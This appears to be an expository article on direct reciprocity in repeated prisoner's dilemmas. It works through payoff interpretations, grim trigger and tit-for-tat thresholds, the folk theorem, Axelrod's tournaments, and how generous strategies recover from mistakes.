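# Direct and indirect reciprocity: how repeated games and reputation sustain cooperation, and why experiments record money instead of fitness

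## The prisoner's dilemma and three meanings of a payoff

In biology and economics, reciprocity is a mechanism by which helping others can benefit the helper. Someone gives something up to help another and later gets something back, either from the recipient or from third parties who heard about the help. Biologists use it to explain how such sacrifices between unrelated individuals can survive natural selection, and economists use it to explain why people who could cheat one another often don't. Both fields study it with the same few mathematical games, in which a "player" is anyone who makes a choice and a "payoff" is what a player gets as a result of all the players' choices. In the biological theory, payoffs are effects on survival and reproduction, but the experiments that test the theory on people mostly pay money.

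### One round of the game

Most of this work starts from the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the game is usually credited to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that studied military strategy. In early 1950 they persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker, another mathematician, added the story about prisoners to explain the game to an audience of psychologists.

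In the story, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and makes each the same offer. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the first goes free and the second serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can only get them token sentences on a lesser charge. Staying silent is called cooperating, because it helps the other suspect, and confessing is called defecting.

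Game theorists write the four outcomes as a table. The first payoff in each cell goes to the player who chooses the row, and the second goes to the player who chooses the column.

| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | R, R (3, 3) | S, T (0, 5) |
| **Row player defects** | T, S (5, 0) | P, P (1, 1) |

T stands for the temptation to defect on a cooperator, R for the reward of mutual cooperation, P for the punishment of mutual defection, and S for the "sucker's payoff" of the player who cooperates alone. The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever T > R > P > S. The usual example is T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Rossetti and Hilbe (2023), in *Direct reciprocity among humans*, trace these values to a 1981 study by Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton and see nothing else special about them.

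If the other player cooperates, defecting brings 5 and cooperating brings 3. If the other player defects, defecting brings 1 and cooperating brings 0. Defecting does better either way, so game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. If both players defect, they get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither player can gain by changing their own move alone.

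This argument requires a player to know only how their own payoffs rank, so it would still hold if the 5 were 500. The sizes of the payoffs matter when the players meet more than once. Most models of repeated games therefore add the condition 2R > T + S, which holds for the customary numbers because 6 is more than 5. Without it, two players could do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating every time.

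In a simpler version, the donation game, a player who cooperates bears a cost c and the other player receives a larger benefit b, so R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c whatever the other player does. With the usual numbers, it lowers the payoff by 2 against a cooperator and by 1 against a defector, so the donation game is only one kind of prisoner's dilemma.

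Ordinary trade has the same form. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each must decide separately whether to hand theirs over. Whoever gives away a cap loses its value to them (c), and the other person gains something they value more (b). Both would be better off after a swap, but each would do even better by keeping their own cap and receiving the other's.

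### What the numbers count

Two strangers each choose, at the same time, whether to give up 1 euro so that the other gets 3. They will never meet again, and neither learns who the other is. This is a one-shot anonymous donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, and the numbers in its payoff table can mean three different things.

A payoff can be the money a participant earns from an outcome. In the gift example, the giver loses 1 euro and the stranger gains 3. "Defection is best" then means that, whatever the stranger does, a person ends up 1 euro richer by keeping the euro than by giving it. It does not follow that people will keep the euro, or that they would be foolish to give it.

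They can also be utility. Utility is a number that represents a person's preferences over outcomes, including any concern for other people. Suppose the giver values a euro in the stranger's pocket at half a euro in her own. Giving costs her 1 and is worth 1.5 to her, so she prefers to give. With that preference the four outcomes look like this from her side:

| She | The stranger | Her money | The stranger's money | Her utility |
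|---|---|---|---|---|
| gives | gives | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| keeps | gives | 3 | −1 | 2.5 |
| gives | keeps | −1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| keeps | keeps | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the money column, keeping pays more whether the stranger gives (3 against 2) or keeps (0 against −1). In the utility column, giving is better in both cases (3 against 2.5 and 0.5 against 0). The two people are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma in terms of earnings, but she is not in one in terms of her preferences. Her game is closer to what *Helping in humans and other animals* (Bshary and Raihani, 2017) lists as the prisoner's delight, in which helping yields the higher payoff no matter how the partner behaves. She prefers to give when she values the stranger's euro at more than a third of her own. Below that, she prefers to keep the money, and "defection is best" is true of her preferences too.

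The story of the two suspects stipulates that both care much more about their own freedom than about each other, but an experimenter who pays participants in euros cannot stipulate how much they care about each other.

Game theorists have long held that utilities should include everything that moves a player, and some conclude that nobody can cooperate in a real one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The economist Ken Binmore defends a strong form of this view, in which the theorist gives an outcome a larger number because the player would choose it, so a player who cooperates was by definition playing some other game. Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, agrees that nobody can cooperate in a real one-shot prisoner's dilemma but rejects Binmore's argument for it. Players choose only their own moves, so they cannot choose between every pair of outcomes.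 In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but neither can choose one over the other. Choices made in the game therefore cannot determine all the numbers in the table, and Lehtinen treats the numbers as representing preferences that the players already have.

The disagreement between Binmore and Lehtinen affects how to read an experiment. On Binmore's account, defection in a true prisoner's dilemma is a matter of definition, so no observation could count against it. On Lehtinen's, it rests on the assumption that people choose what they prefer, which a confused player can violate. On both accounts, if somebody gives away the euro, the sums of money did not fully describe that person's situation, and the gift is not evidence against the dominance argument.

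Finally, the numbers can be fitness, an individual's expected contribution to future generations relative to others in the population. "Defection is best" is then a prediction about which kind of individual will be more common in later generations. In *Modeling Social and Evolutionary Games*, Potochnik describes the usual account of how biologists adapted game theory, in which they replaced utility with fitness and rational deliberation with natural selection. Potochnik thinks this account exaggerates the gap between human behaviour and evolved traits.

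The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) has the calculation for a large population whose members meet at random. Let p be the share of cooperators and F₀ the fitness everyone has before playing. The expected fitness of a cooperator and of a defector are

W_C = F₀ + pR + (1 − p)S

W_D = F₀ + pT + (1 − p)P

Defectors' fitness exceeds cooperators' by p(T − R) + (1 − p)(P − S), which is positive for any p because both brackets are positive in any prisoner's dilemma. If each type reproduces in proportion to its fitness, the share of cooperators changes from p to p × W_C / W in the next generation, where W_C is cooperators' fitness and W is the population's average fitness. Since W_C is less than W, the share falls every generation.

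Suppose everyone has a base fitness of 10, cooperating lowers the actor's fitness by 1 and raises the partner's by 3, and half the population cooperates at first. Cooperators then have a fitness of 10.5 and defectors 11.5, for an average of 11, so about 47.7 per cent of the next generation cooperates. In the generation after that, about 45.5 per cent does. Cooperation keeps declining until it has almost vanished, and average fitness falls towards 10, although a population of only cooperators would average 12. The model doesn't assume that individuals want or decide anything, so it applies to bacteria as well as to people.

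"Reproduction" in such a model can also be cultural, meaning that individuals copy the behaviour of those who do well. If people copy whoever earns most, money can replace fitness in the equations, but this assumption about how people learn needs its own evidence.

How giving away 1 euro affects the giver's fitness depends on the giver's circumstances. For someone with a steady salary, losing 1 euro very probably has no measurable effect on the expected number of children, but for someone short of food it might matter. The effect of the 3 euros on the stranger's fitness likewise depends on the stranger's circumstances. If word of the gift got out and brought the giver help in a bad year, the gift could even increase the giver's lifetime fitness. The money payoffs stay at −1 and +3 in all these cases.

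### Two uses of the word altruism

Because the units differ, researchers who agree on every fact about the gift can disagree on whether to call it altruism. Biologists use the word in a strict sense. West, Griffin and Gardner (2007), in *Social semantics*, follow a scheme dating back to Hamilton that classifies social behaviour by its effects on the fitness of the actor and the recipient.

| | Recipient gains fitness | Recipient loses fitness |
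|---|---|---|
| **Actor gains fitness** | Mutual benefit | Selfishness |
| **Actor loses fitness** | Altruism | Spite |

Biological altruism is behaviour that lowers the actor's lifetime fitness and raises another individual's, regardless of intention. The standard example is the honeybee worker, which rears the queen's offspring and almost never has any of its own. Natural selection can preserve such behaviour when the recipients are relatives who carry copies of the same genes.

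The definition counts effects on fitness over the whole lifetime, so a loss today that brings a larger gain next year isn't a cost. It also counts them in absolute terms, not relative to neighbours. Suppose an individual spends 1 unit of fitness to produce 3, which it shares equally with one partner who spent nothing. The individual gains 0.5 overall and the partner gains 1.5. Some biologists have called such behaviour "weakly altruistic", since the actor gains less than its partner. West and colleagues count it as mutual benefit, because the actor has more offspring than it would have had by doing nothing.

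Economists have used "altruism" more loosely. Fehr and Fischbacher, in *The nature of human altruism*, define it as "costly acts that confer economic benefits on other individuals". By that definition, the gift of 1 euro is altruistic whatever its effect on fitness. By the biological definition, we can't tell whether it is altruistic until we know how it affects both people's lifetime fitness.

West and colleagues object that Fehr and Fischbacher seem to measure the cost only over the short term or relative to the people in the interaction, so that their "altruism" can include behaviour that benefits the actor in the end. This seems to me weaker than it looks as an objection to the experiments, because the participants knew when they would not meet again and could not get back the money they gave away in such a game. The objection has more force against Fehr and Fischbacher's comparison with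 animals. They conclude that human altruism goes far beyond anything in the animal world because animals rarely sacrifice fitness for others outside the family, while people often sacrifice money for strangers. That comparison measures the animals' sacrifices in fitness but the people's in money.

Clavien and Chapuisat (2013), in *Altruism across disciplines*, found similar shifts in meaning elsewhere, including in a 2004 article by de Quervain and colleagues that called the punishment of cheats altruistic "in the biological sense" because punishing is costly. They propose calling the biological kind "reproductive altruism" and using "behavioural altruism" for help at a cost, in any currency, that the helper has no foreseeable way to recover. Two further terms describe motives. "Preference altruism" is acting on a preference for others' welfare at some cost to oneself, and "psychological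 altruism" is acting from no self-directed motive at all. An anonymous gift of 1 euro is behavioural altruism, and may or may not be any of the other three.

Under the biologists' definitions, reciprocity is mutual benefit rather than altruism, although Robert Trivers called it "reciprocal altruism" when he brought the idea into evolutionary biology in 1971, and the name stuck. West and colleagues report that Hamilton too thought the name a mistake. Suppose one individual gives up 1 unit of fitness to give another 3, and later the other does the same in return. Each ends up 2 ahead, so both benefit over their lifetimes. Rossetti and Hilbe note that the advantage need not be immediate, as long as it arrives eventually. But the first helper takes a loss at the start, and may never recover it if the other fails to return the help. A tendency to reciprocate can spread only if the returns outweigh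 such losses on average, which depends on how likely the two are to meet again, or on how reliably others learn who has helped.

People who help others can receive help in return through direct or indirect reciprocity. Direct reciprocity means helping or refusing someone based on how they have treated you, while indirect reciprocity means basing that choice on how they have treated others.

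## How repeated play makes cooperation worth its cost

Trivers illustrated direct reciprocity in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* (1971) with a drowning man who has a one-in-two chance of dying unless a stranger jumps in to save him. The rescuer runs a one-in-twenty risk of drowning, and if he drowns, so does the other man. If the two will never meet again, the rescuer gains nothing by taking this risk, and natural selection disfavors jumping in. But if the rescuer later falls in and the man he saved jumps in for him, each man will have run a one-in-twenty risk twice, once as rescuer and once in the water, instead of a one-in-two risk once.

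Jumping in to save a drowning man lowers the rescuer's chance of survival by 0.05, and a rescue in return would raise it by 0.45, from 0.5 to 0.95. So he gains on average if the chance that he will one day need and get the same help is above one in nine. Trivers expected reciprocity mainly in species whose members live long, stay in one place and depend on one another in small groups, because these animals have the most opportunities to return help.

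Economists were studying the same trade-off as a repeated game. Their players try to maximise total utility, whereas Trivers reasoned in terms of fitness, but the algebra is the same.

### A partner who never forgives

Two people play a prisoner's dilemma, and after each round there is a probability δ that they play another. A payoff in the next round counts for δ times its size, because that round may never come, and a payoff two rounds ahead counts for δ² times its size. A player who gets R in every round can therefore expect a total of

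R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

If δ is 0.9, the two players play ten rounds on average, and a reward of 3 per round adds up to 30. Rossetti and Hilbe note that the same sum applies to players who are certain to play forever but value each round's payoffs at δ times the previous round's. Economists often interpret δ this way, as a measure of patience.

Suppose the partner plays "grim trigger": cooperate in the first round, keep cooperating as long as the other player does, and defect for ever after the other player's first defection. Cooperating with this partner in every round brings R / (1 − δ). Defecting brings T once. The partner then defects in every later round, so the best the player can do is defect too and collect P each time, for a total of

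T + δP / (1 − δ)

Cooperation does at least as well when

R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 2/4, or one half. A player who defects gains 2 points now and loses 2 points in every later round, so the player breaks even when there is on average one more round, as there is at δ = 1/2. Postponing the defection doesn't help, because as long as both have cooperated, the player faces the same choice in round ten as in round one.

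In the donation game, T − R is c and T − P is b, so the threshold is c/b. In the drowning example, c = 0.05 and b = 0.45, which gives the one-in-nine figure. For the two strangers who can each give up 1 euro so that the other gets 3, giving is worthwhile if the chance of meeting again is at least one in three.

The threat to defect for ever must also be believable. It is, because a player who expects the other to defect in every future round can do no better than defect too. Economists call such a pair of strategies a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that neither player could gain by changing their own plan at any point, even after someone has defected. Grim trigger also uses the harshest punishment available, so below the threshold no other threat can sustain cooperation in every round.

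The calculation adds up payoffs from different rounds, so a payoff of 4 has to be worth exactly twice as much as a payoff of 2. Expected numbers of offspring can be added this way, but sums of money can only if the player values each additional euro as much as the one before. Economists call this assumption risk neutrality, and Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) use it to calculate the thresholds in their survey of laboratory experiments, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*. If the assumption is wrong, a threshold calculated from the euros may not be the one the participant faces.

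### Why tit-for-tat needs a longer future

Ten years after Trivers's article, the political scientist Robert Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton took the repeated prisoner's dilemma from game theory, used fitness as the payoff, and asked when natural selection would preserve a population of reciprocators. Their reciprocators played tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the partner's previous move.

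Tit-for-tat is more forgiving than grim trigger, and a rival can exploit this. Someone who defects once against a tit-for-tat player gets T instead of R. If the rival then cooperates while the tit-for-tat player retaliates, the rival gets S instead of R in that round, and mutual cooperation resumes in the next. The rival gains T − R now and loses R − S one round later. The detour is unprofitable when δ(R − S) ≥ T − R, or

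δ ≥ (T − R) / (R − S)

With the usual payoffs, the rival gains 2 and then loses 3, so δ must be at least 2/3. For tit-for-tat to be evolutionarily stable, Axelrod and Hamilton require δ to reach both this threshold and the one for grim trigger, (T − R) / (T − P).

No other rival needs checking, because a tit-for-tat player remembers only one round. The rival is always in one of two situations, facing a partner who is about to cooperate or one who is about to defect, and a best reply can make the same choice every time a situation recurs. That leaves only three patterns of play to compare: cooperating throughout, defecting throughout, and alternating between defection and cooperation. These are their expected totals against tit-for-tat with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0:

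| δ | Cooperate throughout | Defect throughout | Alternate, starting with defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 6.67 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.81 |
| 2/3 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 15 | 9 | 13.89 |

At δ = 0.6, the threat of lasting retaliation deters permanent defection, but a rival who alternates between defecting and cooperating still does better than one who always cooperates. Against grim trigger, the alternating rival would get T once, and the partner would never cooperate again.

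In the donation game the two thresholds are the same, because R − S and T − P both equal b. A defector always saves c and forgoes b in the following round, whatever else happens in that round. Forgiveness can make cooperation less stable in other prisoner's dilemmas, so someone who works only with donation games could wrongly conclude that it never does.

Stability here means only that no rare alternative strategy does better. An unconditional cooperator in a population of tit-for-tat players does exactly as well as they do, so selection doesn't remove this strategy. This matters once players make mistakes or defectors arrive. Axelrod and Hamilton also recognised that a population that always defects is stable at any value of δ.

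### A known last round

Everything so far depends on the players not knowing which round is the last. Suppose they know they will play exactly 100 rounds. In round 100 there are no later rounds to influence, so both defect, as they would in a single game. In round 99 each knows the other will defect in round 100 regardless, so cooperating now brings no later benefit, and both defect again. The same reasoning applies to round 98 and so on back to the first round. This argument, called backward induction, holds for any fixed number of rounds that the players know in advance.

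The argument requires the number of rounds to be common knowledge, meaning that both players know it, know that the other knows it, know that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from this common knowledge is enough to make cooperation possible.

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, kept the number of rounds fixed and commonly known but added uncertainty about the partner. They wanted to explain why participants in many experiments had cooperated for at least part of such games and earned more than the theory predicted.

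In this model, Ann cares only about her own total payoff, but the other player, Ben, thinks there is a small probability q that she can only play tit-for-tat. If Ann departs from tit-for-tat, Ben learns that she is an ordinary player, and backward induction leads both to defect until the end. Defecting therefore gives Ann one good round followed by P in every remaining round.

If Ann keeps playing tit-for-tat, Ben remains unsure whether she is a tit-for-tat player, which makes cooperation attractive to him. If she is, cooperating could bring him R in every remaining round. If she isn't, he risks getting S once before he stops. The possible gain grows with the number of rounds left, while the possible loss stays the same. With enough rounds left, Ben does well by cooperating often, and Ann does best by acting like a tit-for-tat player.

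Kreps and colleagues give a formula for how many rounds are enough. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it gives 6/q + 2, where q is Ben's doubt. If q is one in ten, Ann certainly plays tit-for-tat while more than 62 rounds remain. If it is one in a hundred, she does so while more than 602 remain. They acknowledge that the formula overstates the number of rounds needed. They also prove that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that depends on q and the payoffs but not on the length of the game, so almost all the rounds in a long enough game are cooperative.

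Cooperation can last even if Ben knows that Ann is an ordinary player, as long as she isn't sure that he knows. She still imitates tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving him, and he pretends to be deceived because he benefits from the cooperation too.

In another version, each player thinks there is a small chance that the other enjoys returning cooperation and so prefers R to T, even though T is the larger sum in the table. Cooperating until the last few rounds is then an equilibrium, but so is defecting from the start. Cooperation requires doubt about both players' preferences, because if only one player's are in question, both defect throughout.

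Participants who play for money are in much the same position, since they can see each other's earnings in the table but not each other's preferences. Even a purely selfish participant therefore has a reason to cooperate in the early rounds of a game with a known end, so early cooperation is weak evidence of generosity. Cooperation in the final round is harder to explain by self-interest. Andreoni and Miller later tested the model in the laboratory, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, and found that it predicted behaviour well.

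### The folk theorem

When the game has no known end and δ is high enough, permanent cooperation is only one of many equilibria. The general result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it before anybody published a proof. If the players are patient enough, any pattern of play can be an equilibrium, provided that it gives each player a higher average payoff per round than the others could hold them down to.

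In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who always defects never gets less than P. Two players can therefore sustain any achievable pattern that gives both of them more than P on average, by threatening to defect forever if either departs from it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, credit the economist James Friedman with this method of returning to the one-shot equilibrium after any deviation, and prove that the general theorem holds for every two-player game with discounting, even where the threats must be harsher.

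With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, patient players can sustain mutual cooperation, which gives them 3 each, or take turns defecting, which gives them about 2.5 each. They can also sustain a pattern in which Ann defects every third round while Ben always cooperates, so that she averages 3.67 and he averages 2. Ben earns less than he would under mutual cooperation, but he would average only 1 if he stopped cooperating and both defected from then on.

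Some of these patterns are possible even when full cooperation is not. When two players take turns exploiting each other, the one exploited first gets S now and T in the next round, instead of P in both. That is worth accepting when S + δT ≥ P + δP, which for the customary payoffs means δ ≥ 1/4. If δ is at least 1/4 but below 1/2, the grim-trigger threshold for cooperating in every round, the players can therefore take turns but cannot sustain mutual cooperation.

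Permanent defection by both players is an equilibrium at any δ, however close to 1. If the partner will defect no matter what, a player who cooperates gets S instead of P in that round and gains nothing later. A long future makes cooperation possible, but the theory does not predict that it will happen.

The economist Jean Tirole, whom Dal Bó and Fréchette quote, called the abundance of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches". A common response is to assume that the players settle on an equilibrium where no other outcome would be better for everyone. Tirole discussed this assumption for firms that tacitly fix prices. According to Dal Bó and Fréchette, laboratory results contradict it as a general rule, because many pairs fail to cooperate when they could.

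The model of Ann and Ben doesn't remove the problem, because its narrower predictions depend on Ben having one particular doubt, that Ann might be a tit-for-tat player. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that, in a long game with a known end, small doubts of other kinds can support every outcome that the folk theorem allows. A theorist who uses such a doubt to explain cooperation therefore needs separate evidence that people have that particular doubt.

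### Uncertainty about the partner's strategy

The grim-trigger threshold, (T − R) / (T − P), doesn't contain S, the payoff to a player who cooperates while the partner defects. Spagnolo and Blonski observe in *Prisoners' Other Dilemma* that the standard analysis of repeated games generally leaves S out. A player who is certain that the partner is playing grim trigger can ignore S, since a cooperator then never gets it, but a player with any doubt has to consider it. Economists call this doubt strategic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what the other player will do rather than about the rules or payoffs.

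Suppose the partner is equally likely to play grim trigger or to defect in every round, and the player must choose between the same two strategies. These are the expected totals:

| | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Play grim trigger** | R / (1 − δ) | S + δP / (1 − δ) |
| **Always defect** | T + δP / (1 − δ) | P / (1 − δ) |

Because the two kinds of partner are equally likely, grim trigger is at least as good when its row adds up to at least as much as the other. After multiplying by 1 − δ, the condition is

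R + (1 − δ)S + δP ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP + P

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (T + P − S − R) / (T − S)

With the customary payoffs, this threshold is 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a player who is sure the partner will reciprocate. In the donation game it is 2c / (b + c), so the strangers in the euro example need a one-in-two chance of meeting again instead of one in three. If only S changes in the customary payoffs, from 0 to −10, the threshold under even odds rises to about 0.87, while the threshold under certainty stays at 0.5.

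Above this threshold, game theorists call cooperation risk dominant, a term from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's work on games with several equilibria. In *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Spagnolo, Blonski and Ockenfels listed properties that a rule for choosing among equilibria should have. They also arrived at a critical δ strictly above the standard one, and it predicted cooperation well in their experiment.

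Players may not think a partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect, so a more general measure is the basin of attraction of defection. Dal Bó and Fréchette define it as the highest probability of meeting a grim-trigger player at which always defecting is still the best choice. If the basin is 0.8, cooperating is worthwhile only for someone at least 80 per cent confident that the partner plays grim trigger. The basin is 1 when cooperation cannot be an equilibrium.

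The break-even probability x of meeting a grim-trigger player depends on how much grim trigger gains or loses compared with always defecting. Against a defector, it loses P − S, which is 1 with the customary payoffs, and it does so only once because both players defect from the second round on. Against another grim-trigger player, it gains G = R / (1 − δ) − T − δP / (1 − δ), which grows quickly with δ. The two strategies break even when xG = 1 − x, so x = 1 / (1 + G).

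| δ | Average number of rounds | Gain against a grim-trigger player | Basin of attraction of defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 4 | 1/5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 16 | 1/17 |

At δ = 0.5, mutual cooperation is technically an equilibrium, but the slightest doubt about the partner makes defecting the better choice. At δ = 0.9, a player should cooperate even if 90 per cent sure that the partner is a defector, because cooperating loses 1 point if the partner is a defector and gains 16 if not. The figures are the same for tit-for-tat, which makes the same moves as grim trigger against a constant cooperator or a constant defector. But the measure covers only two strategies, while a repeated game has infinitely many, and the calculation would change if the partner might alternate or forgive.

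The same number is also an evolutionary threshold. Suppose payoffs are fitness and individuals in a large population meet at random. Reciprocators then leave more offspring than defectors if their share of the population is larger than the basin, and die out if it is smaller. At δ = 0.9, they need to make up more than about 6 per cent of the population to spread, so a lone reciprocator among defectors would fail. Axelrod and Hamilton suggested that reciprocity could still get started if the first reciprocators met each other more often than by chance, for example because they were relatives.

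## Which reciprocal strategies survive mistakes and evolution

Tit-for-tat can be stable once nearly everyone plays it. Axelrod wanted to know how it would do among many different strategies, so he invited academics and readers of computer magazines to submit programs that would play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another.

### Axelrod's tournaments

Each program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that cooperated at random half the time. Axelrod used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and ranked the programs by their average score. Tit-for-tat, which the mathematician Anatol Rapoport submitted, won the first tournament, which had 14 entries. It also won a second tournament of 63 programs, in which the entrants did not know how long the games would be.

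Tit-for-tat won Axelrod's tournaments without ever outscoring a partner within a game. It defects only after the partner has defected, so it never collects the temptation payoff (T) more often than the sucker's payoff (S). Its high average came from earning 3 points a round with most other programs while losing little to the hostile ones. Axelrod concluded that a good strategy is never the first to defect, retaliates, forgives, doesn't try to beat the partner, and is simple enough for the partner to understand.

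Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the surviving 1980 programs and ran the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63 per cent of the runs. A more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen, which came third in the original tournament, won 31 per cent, so Axelrod could easily have announced a different winner.

Tit-for-tat also benefited from the programs it faced. Many entrants knew the results of the first tournament and wrote programs that would do well when paired with tit-for-tat, and on average the programs cooperated in 75 per cent of their moves. When Knight and colleagues added one to four newer strategies to the original 63, tit-for-tat still won most of the time. But when they added all 209 newer strategies, those that researchers had trained by computer took most of the top places, and the best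 of the originals, Borufsen's program, came 16th.

When Knight and colleagues gave each move a 1 per cent chance of being reversed, the ranking changed even among the original programs. Several programs rose from the middle to the top, and Borufsen's finished tenth, ahead of tit-for-tat. Knight and colleagues concede that the test is a little unfair, because the programmers had no reason to prepare for mistakes.

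### What one mistake does to tit-for-tat

Suppose Ann and Ben both play tit-for-tat, and Ann defects by accident in round 3.

| Round | Ann | Ben | Ann's payoff | Ben's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | defects by mistake | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | defects | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
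| 6 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |

In round 4 Ann copies Ben's cooperation while Ben copies Ann's defection, and they keep swapping roles. Each now averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Only another mistake can end the pattern. Both cooperate again if the player who was about to defect cooperates by accident, but if the other player defects by accident, both defect until the next mistake.

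Let ε be the chance that a move goes wrong, and s the share of rounds in which a tit-for-tat player cooperates in the long run. Such a player cooperates either by correctly copying a cooperative move or by wrongly copying a defection, so

s = (1 − ε)s + ε(1 − s)

The solution is s = 1/2 for any nonzero ε, however small. Two tit-for-tat players end up cooperating as often as two people tossing coins, and average 2.25 points each. The same happens if Ben misremembers Ann's last move, because the equation only requires that he sometimes does the opposite of it.

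Lowering the error rate only delays the decline. If one move in a hundred goes wrong, the first mistake comes after about 50 rounds on average, and a ten-round game has an 82 per cent chance of containing no mistakes. The problem is therefore serious mainly in long relationships.

### Generous tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift

One remedy is to forgive some defections. A player of generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after the partner cooperates, and cooperates with probability g after the partner defects. If g is 1/3, one mistake leads to two retaliatory defections on average before one of the players forgives. If one move in a hundred goes wrong, two such players cooperate about 97 per cent of the time.

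Forgiving too often invites exploitation. In a very long game, a partner who always defects against generous tit-for-tat gets T with probability g and P otherwise. This average is no higher than R if g is at most (R − P)/(T − P). A partner who defects once and then returns to cooperation gains T − R, and loses R − S in the next round with probability 1 − g. That is unprofitable if g is at most 1 − (T − R)/(R − S). The highest safe probability of forgiving is therefore

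g = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the two limits are 1/3 and 1/2, so g is the smaller of the two, 1/3. In the donation game, both limits equal 1 − c/b, which is 2/3 in the example of the two strangers with their euros.

The formula assumes that mistakes are rare and that the game continues almost indefinitely. If the game continues with probability δ, retaliation follows a defection only with probability δ(1 − g), which replaces δ in both thresholds for tit-for-tat. With the usual payoffs, δ(1 − g) must be at least 2/3. The highest safe g is therefore about 0.26 at δ = 0.9 and zero at δ = 2/3, where a player can never safely forgive a defection.

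Win-stay, lose-shift repairs mistakes without randomness. The player repeats the last move after earning T or R and switches after earning P or S. Rossetti and Hilbe describe the same rule as cooperating whenever both players made the same move in the previous round. When Ann defects by accident, she earns T and defects again, while Ben earns S and switches to defecting. Both then earn P, so they return to cooperation two rounds after the mistake.

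Its weakness is that the player keeps giving defectors another chance. Someone who always defects gets T and P in turn, an average of (T + P)/2, so cooperation holds only if

2R > T + P

In the donation game this means b > 2c. The usual payoffs fall on the boundary, because 2 × 3 = 5 + 1, so in a very long game a permanent defector earns as much as each of two cooperators. In shorter games the requirement is δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − P), which no δ below 1 meets with the usual payoffs. In the euro example, with b = 3 and c = 1, δ must be at least 1/2, compared with 1/3 for tit-for-tat.

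Win-stay, lose-shift prevents unconditional cooperators from spreading. A win-stay, lose-shift player who defects by accident against an unconditional cooperator earns T and keeps defecting until another mistake occurs. Unconditional cooperators therefore do badly among win-stay, lose-shift players, whereas they do as well as everyone else among tit-for-tat players who make no mistakes. Tit-for-tat gets started more easily among defectors, because it loses P − S to a defector only once, while win-stay, lose-shift loses it every second round.

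### Why cooperation rises and collapses

Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum proved in 1987 that no pure strategy (one that never randomises) is evolutionarily stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma when the future matters enough. Their proof allows more than one kind of mutant to appear at once. Tit-for-tat withstands any single rare rival if δ is high enough, but it can lose to one rival when another is also present.

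Even when no one makes mistakes, tit-for-two-tats can spread in a population of tit-for-tat players, as long as a few players use suspicious tit-for-tat. Tit-for-two-tats defects only after two defections in a row, while suspicious tit-for-tat defects in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. With the usual payoffs and δ = 0.9, tit-for-tat and tit-for-two-tats players always cooperate with each other, so both expect 30 points from each game. When a tit-for-tat player meets a suspicious player, the two take turns defecting, and the tit-for-tat player expects 23.7 points. A tit-for-two-tats player ignores the opening defection, cooperates from then on and expects 27.

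Permanent defection can be displaced in the same way. Among permanent defectors, suspicious tit-for-tat behaves like permanent defection, so it can become common by chance. Once it has, a tit-for-tat mutant earns an average of 23.7 points from each suspicious player, while a permanent defector earns only 10. Julián García and Matthijs van Veelen later argued that every equilibrium of the repeated game, however cooperative or uncooperative, can be undermined by some sequence of mutants.

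Chance enters such sequences through neutral drift. When two strategies earn the same, selection favours neither, and their shares rise and fall at random. In a tit-for-tat population without mistakes, the share of unconditional cooperators can drift upwards. At δ = 0.9, a permanent defector expects 14 points from a tit-for-tat player and 50 from an unconditional cooperator. The two resident strategies expect 30 from each other, so defectors begin to spread once unconditional cooperators make up more than four ninths of the population.

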